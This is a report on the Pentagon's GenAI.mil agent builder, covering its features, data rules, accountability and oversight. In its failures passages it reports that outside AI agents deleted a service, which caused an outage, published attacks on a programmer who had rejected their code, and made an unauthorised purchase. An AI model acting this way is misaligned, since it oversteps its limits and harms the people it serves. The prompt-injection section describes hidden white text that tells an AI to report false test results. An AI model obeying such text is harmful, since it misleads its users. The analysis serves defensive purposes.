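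The tool might ask whether the office has a template and whether finished action items should appear. She uploads the template and answers that they shouldn't. The resulting agent could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Maintenance Read-Ahead |
| Description | Drafts a one-page read-ahead for the monthly maintenance meeting from the agenda, minutes and slides. |
| Instructions | Draft a one-page read-ahead for the commander, following the template. Start with decisions, then open action items with owner and due date, then two sentences of background per agenda item. Leave out finished items. Use only the attached papers. Write "not stated" for a missing owner or date. |
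| Model | A Pro model, since the task combines several documents |
| Data and tools | None |
| Knowledge | The office's blank template |
| Starter prompt | Draft this month's read-ahead from the papers I've attached. |

Only the template belongs under Knowledge, because it stays the same. She attaches the other papers in the chat each month. If she stored the June minutes under Knowledge, the agent would load them again in July and August, and old action items could end up in a new read-ahead.

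For the first test, she opens Preview and attaches the papers for the June meeting. She wrote the read-ahead for that meeting herself, so she knows what the agent's draft should contain. The May minutes list five action items, and the June slides show that two are finished, but the agent's draft lists all five as open.

The agent has the right papers and was told to leave out finished items, but nothing in its instructions tells it to check the minutes against the slides. She adds a rule in the chat pane:

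> Before you list an action item as open, check whether a newer paper mentions it. Leave the item out if the newer paper reports it finished. If its status is unclear, list it under "Status to confirm" and name the papers.

This time the draft correctly lists three open items. She then opens the Flow tab and reads the instructions to check that the new rule is there and that the tool hasn't changed anything else.

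One corrected draft is weak evidence, since a model can give different answers to the same request. Running the same test again and trying a harder case would give stronger evidence. In the April papers, for example, a slide lists the spare parts for one truck as "shipped". The action item was to install them, so it isn't finished, and a good draft would either keep it open or put it under "Status to confirm". If the officer saves two or three old sets of papers with the correct results, she can repeat the tests whenever she changes the instructions.

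Subagents would probably make this agent worse. If one read the minutes and another read the slides, neither would have both documents needed to tell whether an item was finished.

### A Marine's published configuration

On March 17, 2026, a week after the release, the website of Expert-Driven Development published the full text of a configuration that users can paste into Agent Designer on GenAI.mil. Expert-Driven Development is a training project by Staff Sergeant Jesse C. Morgan of the Marine Corps Detachment at the Presidio of Monterey, California. Morgan (2026) presents it in *Expert-Driven Development* as a way for people who know a problem well to build their own software with AI's help. According to the project's *Project Origin*, the obstacle used to be writing code and is now defining clearly what one needs.

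The agent helps users with Microsoft's Power Platform, a set of products for building small apps, automated processes and reports. There is a simple version, a single agent that takes about three minutes to set up, and a recommended version with a coordinator and four specialist subagents:

- SharePoint Architect designs the lists that store an app's data.
- Power Fx Specialist writes formulas in Power Fx, the language of Microsoft's app builder.
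- Flow Builder designs automated processes, such as sending a request to a supervisor for approval.
- Debugger finds the cause of errors.

The user talks only to the coordinator. If a request is vague, the coordinator asks two or three questions and then chooses a specialist. It sends anything broken to the Debugger first. These routing rules are in the coordinator's instructions. They wouldn't fit in the subagents' descriptions, which the configuration limits to 128 characters each. Google's instructions for the commercial product don't mention such a limit.

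All five agents use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and many of the rules are there to prevent mistakes that the configuration attributes to this model:

- It writes Power Fx formulas in the style of JavaScript, a different language, or uses functions that don't exist.
- It recommends web addresses and services from Microsoft's commercial products that aren't available in the government version.
- It doesn't warn users that some formulas process only the first 500 to 2,000 rows of a list. An app can work in a test with 50 rows and then miss records in a list of 3,000, without showing an error.

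The main remedy is to have the agents ask for the exact names of lists, columns and buttons before writing a formula. The website says that this reduces eight rounds of corrections to one, but gives no test results. This is one user's account of one model, though the mistakes it describes are specific enough for other users to check.

The configuration itself contains mistakes, which anyone who pastes in the text without reading it will copy. The coordinator is instructed never to write formulas, but also to answer questions about Power BI, Microsoft's reporting product, without a specialist. These rules conflict when someone asks for a Power BI formula. The sample list for tracking requests also calculates "Days Open" as the creation date minus today's date, so a request from March 1 would show −10 days on March 11.

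The three minutes also covers only copying the text into the fields. Morgan estimates that a person's first finished tool takes 50 to 90 hours, and the agent helps with only part of that work.

Rules like these can become outdated when the model changes. In the commercial product, Google automatically moved existing agents in its US and global regions from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro by May 17 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash by June 1, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes*. Users could choose a different model in the settings. It is unclear whether Google did the same on GenAI.mil. If it did, an agent tested in April was running on a different model by June, and its owner should have repeated the tests.

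### Does the tool write code?

According to Google's documentation, building an agent in Agent Designer produces a set of filled-in fields, with links to files, data sources and subagents. When someone uses the agent, a Gemini model follows the written instructions. Breaking Defense overstated what the tool does when it wrote that tools like Agent Designer "autonomously code the agent" and called this vibe-coding, a term for having AI write software from a description, often without reading the code. Google Cloud describes the designer pane as "low-code", but the controls it lists there are text fields, menus and a diagram.

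The Marine's configuration supports this. It includes a shorter version of the rules that people without access to Agent Designer can paste into an ordinary GenAI.mil chat. They have to paste it again in every new chat, but otherwise it works similarly.

The difference affects how people should check an agent. Vibe-coded software can contain a security flaw that its owner can't recognize because they can't read code, whereas a supervisor with no technical training can read an agent's instructions and notice that a rule is missing. The supervisor should also check several of the agent's results, because a model may follow an instruction one time and not the next, while ordinary software usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input.

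An agent can write code even if building it took none. The Power Fx Specialist writes almost only code, and the Department of War suggested at the launch that comptrollers could build apps to analyze financial data. Someone who understands the code should review such an app before an office relies on it.

### Which features are confirmed on GenAI.mil

All of the features below are in Google's documentation for the commercial product. The evidence that they also exist on GenAI.mil varies:

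| Feature | Evidence for GenAI.mil |
|---|---|
| Building an agent in plain language | Kelly, Department of War, Olness |
| A choice between guided and manual building | Olness |
| Name, description, instructions and model fields | The Marine's configuration |
| Subagents | The Marine's configuration |
| Reference files | Olness and the Air Force workshop in July |
| Sharing an agent with a team | Department of War |
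| Preview tab, Schedule tab, starter prompts | None of these accounts mentions them |

Some buttons also seem to differ. According to the Marine's configuration, users save an agent by clicking a blue checkmark, while Google's instructions end with the "Create" button. GenAI.mil may have had a different version of the tool in March, so users' screens may not match Google's instructions exactly.

### From Agent Designer to Workflow Builder

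Google Cloud was already documenting Agent Designer in August 2025, months before the Pentagon got it. The company added the Flow diagram as a preview that November and declared the tool ready for general use on January 12, 2026. Direct sharing between colleagues followed on February 23, about two weeks before the release on GenAI.mil.

Google has since renamed the commercial version. On September 3, 2026, Google Cloud announced the general release of "Workflow Builder (formerly Agent Designer)". Its release notes had still used the old name on August 13. Google Cloud didn't give a reason for the change, but it had added workflows to the tool, which it began offering to selected customers in June and made generally available in September.

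Google Cloud's *Workflow Builder overview* divides what people can build into chat agents and workflows. In March, Agent Designer produced chat agents, which respond to what the user writes and can be single-step or multi-step. A workflow follows a sequence of steps that its builder set in advance. A model can do some of the steps, and a person can approve the result of a step before the next step begins.

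For the monthly read-ahead, a workflow could collect the papers a week before the meeting, have a model draft the page, and email it to the commander once the officer approves it. The approval can be a separate step in the workflow, so the email doesn't go out until someone completes that step. A chat agent may have only a written instruction not to send anything without approval, which the model could fail to follow.

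It is unclear whether the new name or the workflows have reached GenAI.mil. Olness's August briefing came before the change, but Google's sponsored Defense One article still used the old name in November. The Pentagon may have an older version, or Google may have kept the name its defense customers know.

The new name changes little for someone building an agent. Google Cloud's current instructions for chat agents are almost the same as its spring instructions for Agent Designer, apart from added advice on models and large files. Pentagon staff looking for help online should search for both names.

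## What can the agents reach and do on their own?

In spring 2026, an agent on GenAI.mil could start on a schedule and read the public web and any files its user uploaded. It couldn't open the user's email or shared folders, send anything, or remember an earlier session. According to an August briefing, agents can also query one of the department's own data stores, but the evidence for that is thin. In late September, Google was still waiting for approval to connect email and file stores at the Pentagon's security level.

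Whether such a tool counts as an "agent" depends on the definition. Nextgov described agents as autonomous systems that work "without human intervention at each turn", which fits an assistant that reads three papers and summarizes them after a single request. Breaking Defense gave more ambitious examples, such as replying to emails and updating software. Those examples were about AI agents in general, but because they appeared in an article on the Pentagon's agents, readers could easily assume that staff had agents that could do these things.

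This question is more useful when split into four: whether an agent can start without a prompt, read from other systems, act in other systems, and remember earlier work. An agent can have any one of these abilities without the others.

### A user's account

The most detailed public account of the agents' limits comes from Silas Schaeffer, a contractor at the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency, which works on recovering missing or captured personnel. In DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*, Schaeffer called the new agent tool largely "a customizable chatbot builder". He had used it to build an agent that wrote a brief on personnel recovery news every morning. He found scheduled tasks like this promising, but thought the tool's limits kept it from being a true agent.

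Schaeffer is one user describing the version he had that spring, but most of his complaints are about missing features, which a regular user can report reliably. His remarks on how often other features failed are harder to weigh because he gave no counts.

### Starting without a prompt

Schaeffer's morning brief is good evidence that scheduling works on GenAI.mil. The user sets the time once, and the agent runs without anyone typing a request. Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, told Nextgov in April that the platform "can run tasks on its own", and in this narrow sense he was right.

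A schedule gives an agent little independence, since a person has already decided what it will do and when. An event trigger gives it more, because the agent starts when something happens, such as a form arriving. Google Cloud mentioned both schedules and event triggers for the commercial product in September 2026, but there is no public evidence of event triggers on GenAI.mil. Olness described AI that would watch for parts failing early and automatically start a review of the relevant military standard, but he called this "the ultimate vision".

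Scheduled agents run unattended, so the user learns that one stopped halfway or missed a source only by reading the result. Each run also uses computing power. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported that Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, was worried about computing capacity and wanted the department to choose models of the right size for each task. Many agents producing daily briefs that nobody reads would add to that problem.

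### Reading from other systems

Schaeffer's agents could draw only on public sources and uploaded files. They couldn't reach email or SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents. This hardly matters for a news brief, but the officer preparing the monthly read-ahead still has to collect all the papers, and the agent saves only some of the writing.

The commercial version of Agent Designer could already connect to Gmail, Google Drive and the project tracker Jira that spring, according to Google Cloud. Such a link is called a connector, and Google offers two types:

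- A federated connector passes the user's request to the other system and brings back matching results in real time. Gemini Enterprise doesn't keep a copy in its index.
- An ingestion connector copies the material into Google Cloud beforehand and searches the copy.

If a colleague has just corrected the May meeting minutes, a federated connector should find the corrected version, but an ingestion connector may return the old one until its copy is updated.

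Google has had to get these connectors approved for government use, and the approvals came in stages. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* lists the features federal agencies can use under each set of security rules. In April 2026, the only data stores it listed as authorized were Google's Cloud Storage, for storing files, and BigQuery, for analyzing large data sets. In July, Google Cloud still told agencies to turn off the use of files from Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive.

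On August 31, Google made federated connectors available under FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the government's general approval program for cloud services. By September 24, Google Cloud's list of connectors authorized at that level included Gmail, Google Drive and several outside products, among them the version of Microsoft Office 365 made for the Defense Department. GenAI.mil runs at Impact Level 5, and Google described approval of the federated connectors at that level as "pending".

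This guidance is for all federal customers and doesn't describe GenAI.mil's own settings. In April, for example, Google Cloud listed Agent Designer only as submitted for approval at Impact Level 4, while a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the department's agents were authorized at Level 5. The department could therefore have approved an email connector without Google changing its list. But as of early December 2026 there is no public evidence that it did, and Schaeffer's experience closely matches the April guidance.

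GenAI.mil gained the policy documents from GAMECHANGER as one source beyond public web pages and users' uploads. The CDAO didn't explain whether staff-built agents can search these documents or only the standard chat can.

### Querying the War Data Platform

A link to the War Data Platform, the department's central data store (called Advana until January 2026), would be a much bigger change. The platform draws on more than 700 data sources, according to DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026).

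In his August briefing for the Defense Logistics Agency's standardization program, Olness wrote that custom agents can connect directly to the platform and query live data alongside uploaded documents. He didn't explain the technical steps, but the invented example below shows how such a query normally works.

1. A maintenance officer asks her agent how many alternators of a certain model failed in the past year.
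2. The model finds no answer in its files, so it writes a data request. It sends this through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules that lets one program request data from another.
3. The request carries the officer's identity, and the War Data Platform checks which data sets she is allowed to see.
4. The platform returns the records she has permission for, or refuses the request.
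5. The model uses the records to write an answer.

Olness confirmed that the AI has the same permissions on the War Data Platform as the person using it, so it can't fetch a data set that the person isn't authorized to view. Besides having access to GenAI.mil, users have to request the right roles on the platform.

Sharing an agent therefore doesn't share the data behind it. If a colleague without access to maintenance records asks the agent about them, the platform should block the request.

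Partial access is trickier. Suppose the Army recorded 120 failures and the Marine Corps 45, but the officer can see only the Army's records. The agent might answer "120" without mentioning that the true total is 165. The officer should ask which data sets the answer covers.

#### How strong is the evidence?

Some details in the briefing suggest a working connection between GenAI.mil and the War Data Platform. Olness named the permissions that users need, pointed them to training on "Prompting for Structured Data", and wrote that the combination of the two "is happening now on the unclassified network."

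Olness's only example of a custom agent using the platform is labeled "visionary". This agent would check a contractor's proposal against a military standard for environmental testing, look up the contractor's past parts failures, and combine both in a risk report. The briefing's other examples are sample questions for the AI, and Olness gave no data returned in response to them.

Olness also started the briefing by prompting an AI tool, and a model can easily describe a planned feature as if it already existed. At least one technical claim in the briefing is too strong. A model using retrieval-augmented generation can still add things it learned in training, but according to the briefing it can answer only from the uploaded documents.

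Other sources give only partial support. Two days after the briefing, DefenseScoop reported that the War Data Platform supplies data to AI systems and agents, but didn't connect the platform with GenAI.mil or Agent Designer. The department didn't award the main contract for integrating the platform's data until June 25, when it went to Accenture Federal Services for up to $821 million over five years. Upgrading the layer that combines the data was still listed as near-term work.

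Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies asked DefenseScoop why, after billions in earlier contracts, the military still had no integrated data for operations and planning. Stanley was more positive, saying the platform had added dozens of live data feeds during the recent military operation Epic Fury. This is evidence that the platform can serve data quickly to some applications, but it doesn't show that an agent built by an ordinary user can get the data.

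In late September, Stanley said the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents, Harper reported, so the work sounds unfinished. Most likely, some connection exists for users with the right permissions, but it is too early to conclude that staff routinely use it in agents they built themselves.

### Acting in other systems

Schaeffer's agent could write the morning brief, but he couldn't set it to email the brief to his team, or even to himself, so a person had to deliver it every day.

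Getting a finished file out of GenAI.mil was also difficult. According to Schaeffer, its document tool failed regularly and often had trouble with tables and fonts. The platform couldn't produce a downloadable spreadsheet, so users copied the text and built one by hand. This would be a nuisance with a budget agent, whose output normally belongs in a spreadsheet, and the copying could introduce errors.

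Google hadn't promised more than this at the launch. None of the agents in Kelly's examples sends a message or changes a record. Press descriptions of agents that answer email went well beyond Google's announcement.

The restriction also prevents some accidents. Breaking Defense cited three cases of agents outside the Pentagon reportedly going wrong. An Amazon agent deleted a software service and caused a 13-hour outage, another agent published essays attacking a programmer who had rejected its code, and an agent running a vending machine bought a PlayStation 5. Each agent was able to change software, publish or spend money. An agent that can only return text to its user can't do any of these things, although someone may still act on a mistake in the text.

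The commercial product gained much more power to act during 2026:

- From May 27, users could have it send and schedule messages in Slack, a workplace chat service.
- From September 3, workflows could search and take actions in Gmail, Outlook and SharePoint, among other products.
- From September 29, its Outlook connector could create, forward and reply to messages and add attachments.

By the end of September, a company using Google Cloud's commercial version could probably have automated Schaeffer's brief from the search to the email. The Pentagon would need the same kind of connector, but those were still awaiting approval at Impact Level 5. Even after approval, an administrator would have to turn the connector on.

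Google's staff described agents that can take actions as a future development. In June, Elizabeth Moon of Google Public Sector said that a goal was to let everyone in an organization build agents that connect to existing systems. In AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, an article Google sponsored that summer, Jonathan Hudgins of Google said that the agent uses he saw were generally administrative and low risk, with people still reviewing the output. The article calls systems that plan and carry out tasks under human supervision the "next horizon". Google had good reason to advertise such agents if the Pentagon already had them, so these statements are fairly good evidence that they weren't yet common there.

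A programmer might in principle get around the missing email step by writing a small program that requests the brief and emails it, using an API that GenAI.mil introduced to let other software use its models. But Schaeffer wrote that users often had connection failures and errors when they tried to link the API with their development tools. The workaround also requires programming skills, which Agent Designer is supposed to make unnecessary.

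ChatGPT's arrival on the platform in August didn't clearly close the gap either. According to Vincent, the department listed ChatGPT's core features as chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with saved instructions), and said more features would follow over time. It didn't mention connectors.

### Remembering earlier work

An agent keeps its instructions and reference files from one session to the next, but Schaeffer's agents couldn't refer to the user's previous conversations in a new chat.

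This affects even a simple news brief. If the agent reports on Monday that a pilot is missing, it can't refer back to that report on Tuesday. It may repeat the story as new, or report the rescue without linking it to the earlier item. The user can upload Monday's brief, but then the agent no longer runs entirely by itself. Fixed preferences, such as format, are easier because the user can write them into the instructions.

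Schaeffer suggested that the separation between chats might be a security measure. This is plausible, since memory could carry sensitive details from one task into another. The commercial product has a memory feature, but in July and September Google Cloud listed it among the features agencies may need to turn off because it wasn't authorized for FedRAMP High or Impact Level 4. No public evidence shows that GenAI.mil had added it by early December.

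#### The context limit

Within a single session, a model is also limited by its context window, the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can take into account at once. The window has to hold the agent's instructions, any files loaded in full, the conversation so far and the answer the model is writing.

Suppose the context window holds 1,000,000 tokens. Instructions of 2,000 tokens and files of 800,000 leave 198,000 for everything else. If a long conversation uses that up, the software has to either stop or remove or shorten some earlier material. If it removes the page with a deadline on it, the model can no longer use the deadline.

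Schaeffer wrote that when a task was too large, the system quickly reached its context window limit and the user had to tell the agent to continue. The cause may instead have been the limit on the length of a single answer, because telling a model to continue helps with that limit but doesn't make room in a full context window. Either way, nobody is there to type "continue" when a scheduled agent stops at six in the morning, so splitting the task into smaller parts is safer.

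### Sharing agents with colleagues

The department had advertised sharing agents at the launch, but Schaeffer found it awkward. He had to add users one by one and couldn't send them a link, so colleagues had to know where to look in the agent menu. A separate feature let users share a chat, but only as a snapshot, so they couldn't work in it together.

Since June 9, users of Google's commercial product have been able to share an agent with a whole group if an administrator allows it. Since September 21, administrators have been able to transfer a shared agent to a new owner, according to Google Cloud.

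The transfer feature would be particularly useful to the military, where people often change jobs every two to three years, as AFCEA pointed out. Google turns off an agent's schedule when the agent is transferred, and the new owner has to turn it back on. If GenAI.mil gets the feature and an officer forgets this step, the morning brief will stop arriving. It is unclear whether either improvement has reached the Pentagon.

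### The four abilities compared

All dates are in 2026.

| Ability | GenAI.mil in spring | Later evidence for the Pentagon | Commercial product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting without a prompt | Schaeffer: yes, on a schedule | No public evidence of event triggers by early December | Google Cloud, September 21: schedules and event triggers |
| Reading from other systems | Schaeffer: only public sources and uploaded files | Olness, August 5: War Data Platform, not independently confirmed; Google Cloud, September 24: live email and file connectors pending at IL5 | Google Cloud, spring: Gmail, Google Drive and Jira |
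| Acting in other systems | Schaeffer: no, not even emailing its own user | AFCEA, summer: agents that plan and carry out tasks are the "next horizon" | Google Cloud, September 29: creates, forwards and replies to Outlook messages |
| Remembering earlier work | Schaeffer: no memory between sessions | Google Cloud, September 24: memory not authorized at IL4 | Google Cloud, September 24: yes, unless an administrator turns it off |

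## What data may the agents handle, and who answers for their mistakes?

Pentagon staff may give the agents most controlled unclassified information (CUI), but not health records or classified data. The rules on personal information conflict. Whoever uses an agent's output is accountable for it, even if someone else built the agent. The Defense Department has published no figures on how often people catch the agents' mistakes. It also has no public, department-wide rule for approving or retiring the agents that staff build.

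### Which data staff may enter

The U.S. Marine Corps' January 2026 order, *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*, allows Marines to enter CUI on GenAI.mil but prohibits classified information, protected health information (PHI) and personally identifiable information (PII). PHI is roughly medical information about an identifiable person. PII is information that identifies someone, such as a Social Security number. ExecutiveGov reported that the Navy also prohibits PHI and PII on the platform. In his August briefing, Olness listed classified data, PII and PHI as strictly prohibited.

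One guide for Marines, Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, has a looser rule on personal information:

| Source | CUI | PII | PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Marine Corps, January 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| ExecutiveGov, on the Navy's memo | Yes | No | No |
| Olness, August 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Semper Admin Portal, undated | Yes | 36 categories | No |

The guide bases its list of data types on a separate data-handling authorization for GenAI.mil. The authorization is probably newer than the January order, and another page of the Semper Admin Portal still has the old rule.

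A complete ban on PII would be hard to follow because meeting notes include the names of people who agreed to do things, and Google suggested using agents to draft employee award submissions, which also include names. The 36 categories may be meant to allow such ordinary uses while keeping out more sensitive details.

Users may also need separate approval to use data that the platform is authorized to hold. Later in 2026, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* required a privacy impact assessment and approval for each specific use of PII or PHI, whatever the platform's accreditation. A Marine who wants an agent to sort a personnel roster should therefore seek approval first, even if the roster contains only authorized categories of data.

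The shorthand "approved for CUI" can mislead people because the categories overlap. Tully Legal, a law firm that writes about military law, gives PII and health data as examples of CUI. A clerk might think she can upload a list of medical appointments marked "CUI", but she can't, because the list is also PHI.

### Google's promise not to train on the data

Gemini for Government comes with a "Data Privacy Guarantee" that Google doesn't train its foundation models on customer data, Elizabeth Moon of Google Public Sector wrote in June. Foundation models are the large general models that a company builds its products on. Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, so one trained on the Pentagon's uploads could reveal parts of them to outsiders.

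The guarantee is about training and doesn't cover how long the platform keeps staff uploads or who in the department can read them. GenAI.mil has had persistent chat histories since its release, according to the Semper Admin Portal. Someone who pastes in prohibited data should therefore assume the platform has stored it.

Google's promise also covers only Google's models. Olness said on August 5 that queries on GenAI.mil don't train public commercial models, but ChatGPT and Grok didn't join the platform until more than three weeks later.

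### What an Authorization to Operate certifies

A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the agents have a formal Authorization to Operate at Impact Level 5. To grant this authorization, a senior official reviews a system's security and accepts the remaining risk of running it. The review covers things like who can log in, how the system encrypts data, what it records, and how its operators respond to an intrusion.

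It doesn't establish that an agent's answers are correct. A perfectly secure system could still store a wrong number, such as the invented $600 for fuel in the budget example.

The authorization is also for the platform as a whole, and an agent built on it doesn't necessarily get its own review. In the Marine Corps, tools built on an enterprise platform need no further cybersecurity action as long as they stay within the platform's authorization. This is sensible for security, since staff build far too many agents for anyone to review each one. But colleagues may start using a shared agent before anyone other than its builder has read its instructions.

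### Aggregation: when unclassified facts add up to a secret

Unclassified facts can reveal something classified when someone combines them. Olness warned about this danger, calling it "classification by aggregation", or the mosaic effect.

Suppose a site has three radars, and a maintenance officer asks her agent for a summary of parts delays. The details are invented, and each fact is unclassified:

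| Document | Fact |
|---|---|
| Maintenance record | Radars 1 and 2 are out of service until a part arrives |
| Supplier's delivery notice | The part will arrive on September 20 |
| Overhaul schedule | Radar 3 will be out of service from September 8 to 15 |

Together, the documents show that the site will have no working radar from September 8 to 15. That information would be valuable to an enemy, and the department might well classify it. The officer never asked about radar coverage, but the agent may include the gap in its summary as a helpful detail, which would put the information on an unclassified network.

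People could always make this mistake, but agents make it easier. Without an agent, the officer might have had to request the documents from three offices, and someone might have asked why she wanted them. An agent can combine them in seconds, and she can schedule it to do so every week with nobody watching.

Access controls don't solve the problem. If the agent gets its data from the War Data Platform, the platform approves every request because the officer is allowed to see each of the three data sets, but it doesn't check what the answers reveal together. The model can't reliably detect this either, since the guidance on what is classified for a particular radar may itself be prohibited on an unclassified network.

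Olness advised extreme caution when combining different data sets in a single prompt. Splitting the questions across several prompts in the same chat wouldn't help much, because the model can still use its earlier answers. It is safer to decide which data sets an agent needs before building it, and to leave out the rest. The officer's agent could answer questions about parts delays without the overhaul schedule.

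### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions for an AI model in something the model will read, such as a document, web page or email. The attack works because the model receives the user's instructions and the document as text in the same input. Developers train models to follow the user's instructions and treat the document as information, but this training doesn't always work.

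For example, a supplier could add a line to a proposal in white text on a white background, telling any AI that reads it to report that the product passed all its tests. A contracting officer wouldn't see the line, but the software that extracts text for her agent would pick it up. If the agent followed the instruction, it would recommend a product that had failed. She could catch this by looking for the test results in the proposal, which is another reason to check an agent's sources.

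Soon after GenAI.mil opened, security experts warned that prompt injection could enable espionage if someone compromised an account or workstation, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform*.

Neither Google nor the department has published how often such attacks succeed against the platform's agents. Moon wrote that Google's Model Armor, which filters a model's inputs and outputs, provides "comprehensive protections" against prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data. She gave no success rate, and it is unclear whether GenAI.mil uses Model Armor.

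Even a low success rate could leave a substantial risk, because attackers can try repeatedly. If an attack worked one time in 100 and an attacker planted it in 100 documents, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, assuming the attempts were independent.

The damage from a hidden instruction depends on what the agent can do. The agents that staff described in the spring couldn't send email, so an attack could mostly just distort the text they returned. Email connectors would make an attack more dangerous, because an agent that reads incoming mail constantly takes in text from strangers, and one that can also send mail gives an attacker a way to get information out. The department should decide how it will test for such attacks before it turns the connectors on.

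### Who is accountable

Users answer for the agents' mistakes. Olness wrote that full accountability for engineering and acquisition decisions remains with the human user, "never the AI". Under the Marine Corps' January order, as summarized by the Semper Admin Portal, users must verify every output before using it for official purposes and remain accountable. The stated reason is that the tools can produce inaccurate, biased or incomplete output and may answer the same request differently each time. Information security officers are separately responsible for checking that users follow the rules for CUI.

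Marines must also label products they made with AI's help, according to Semper Admin Portal's *Practical SI Use for Marines* (SI is the portal's term for AI). A commander who sees that label on a staff estimate knows to ask who checked the numbers.

Users are also responsible for respecting copyrights and license terms. Many technical standards belong to private organizations that sell them, and Olness told engineers that they were directly responsible for complying with those terms when they gave such standards to the AI. Approval to handle CUI doesn't include permission to upload a document whose license forbids it.

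Service members can face punishment as well. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for the armed forces, has no article on AI, but Tully Legal argues that several existing articles cover misuse of AI tools. Deliberately entering classified data is the clearest case. It is harder to say how a commander or court would treat a sergeant who skimmed an agent's draft and passed on a mistake in it.

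These rules fit best when the same person builds and uses an agent. Suppose a captain builds a budget agent with last year's lodging rate in its instructions and shares it with 40 colleagues. Each of them is accountable for the budgets they submit, but they may not know where the rate came from, and only the captain can correct it for everyone. The captain's responsibility to them is unclear. An office could address this by putting the owner's name and the date of the last check in each agent's description.

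### Do people catch the mistakes?

The department relies heavily on human review but hasn't published any measurement of how well it works on GenAI.mil. Reviewers may miss errors because people tend to check a machine's suggestions less carefully than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. A full review also takes some of the time the agents are supposed to save.

Even a small error rate can produce many mistakes on a platform of this size. In April, staff used agents about 180,000 times a week. If 1 percent of those sessions had produced a serious mistake and reviewers had caught 90 percent of the mistakes, 180 a week would have gotten through. Both percentages are invented, and many sessions never lead to an official document. The department would need the real error and detection rates to know whether human review, its main safeguard, is good enough.

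With fairly little effort, a unit could test how well its reviewers catch mistakes. It could insert known mistakes into a sample of drafts, give the sample to the usual reviewers without saying which drafts were altered, and count how many of those mistakes they find.

### Training

By March 2026, about 26,000 people had completed AI training since GenAI.mil opened in December, while 1.2 million had used the chatbot, Engadget reported. The number trained was about 2 percent of the number of users.

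The other 98 percent weren't necessarily unprepared. Upcoming sessions were fully booked, which suggests the figure counts people who attended scheduled classes. It may leave out those who took a short online course, learned from a colleague or had training before December. Some of the 1.2 million had probably tried the chatbot only once.

Still, when the platform opened, DefenseScoop reported that staff who had never really used a language model were being told to do so without clear guidance or warning. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force complained that it had been "shoved into our face".

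Training has been available since the first day. The Department of War offers it free to all employees, and Google holds regular sessions and office hours with the CDAO, according to Google Cloud. Demand for training seems to exceed supply. At the Air Force workshop in July, even the smaller sessions on prompts and agents filled past capacity, Highland wrote. The Marine Corps' AI lead told MeriTalk that further adoption would depend less on technology than on training, leadership and showing people how the tools help with their daily work.

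By August, according to Olness, all users had to complete training on the rules of behavior, data security and how to spot hallucinations. If this requirement already existed in March, either most users ignored it or the figure of 26,000 counted something else. Training on Agent Designer was among the "advanced" modules he suggested people look for, so staff can apparently build and share an agent without being taught how to test it.

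The department hasn't published a newer total for people trained. The first 26,000 completed their training in about 13 weeks, or about 2,000 a week. At that pace, about 82,000 would have been trained by late September, or 5 percent of the 1.7 million users Harper (2026) reported then in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*. The pace may well have increased since March, especially if training became mandatory.

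### Failures elsewhere and the Pentagon's reply

Skeptics in Breaking Defense's article pointed to the three accidents outside the Pentagon described earlier. The most instructive is the one at Amazon, where the agent reportedly chose to upgrade a software service by deleting it and starting over. The agent didn't need anyone's approval to do this.

In response, Robert Malpass, the Pentagon's deputy CDAO for intelligence, praised a test and evaluation team for working "tirelessly" on how to evaluate the safety, trust and reliability of work that uses AI. The unnamed official said the Impact Level 5 authorization showed that the system met rigorous security controls and had clear operational boundaries.

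The second answer is only partly relevant. A security authorization sets boundaries that limit the damage an agent can do, but the rest of it is about keeping out intruders and preventing data leaks. In all three cases, the agent made a bad decision with access it already had.

Malpass's answer is more relevant, but he described work on methods and gave no results. His team can't have tested every custom agent, because staff were building about 20,000 a week. The team could test the prebuilt agents, the most popular shared agents and a random sample of the rest. Publishing even a summary of the results would make the Pentagon's case much stronger.

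Officials also warned against moving too slowly. Andrew Mapes, the acting principal deputy CDAO, described AI as a race and said the department couldn't wait five to ten years to introduce something new. That is a fair argument against slow procurement, but a weaker one against testing an agent that drafts staff estimates, since the testing might take a few days.

### What the Government Accountability Office found

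The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, is about Responsible AI, the department's term for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The CDAO oversees this work through several offices, including a Responsible AI Division. The division's job is to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to remove policy barriers to adoption.

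In February, a month before the agents came out, the division had filled only three of its ten authorized positions (also reported in Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring. One of the ten positions was for an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

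Other parts of the program were also behind. Twenty-nine of the 64 lines of work in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The council that coordinates the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It has resumed meeting but has no charter to define its responsibilities or how often it should meet.

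The restructuring followed a change in the chain of command. Until August 2025, the CDAO reported to the deputy secretary of defense. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who also promotes GenAI.mil. This may speed up decisions, but it puts the people who check AI systems under the person most publicly committed to adopting them quickly.

#### Does the report cover GenAI.mil's agents?

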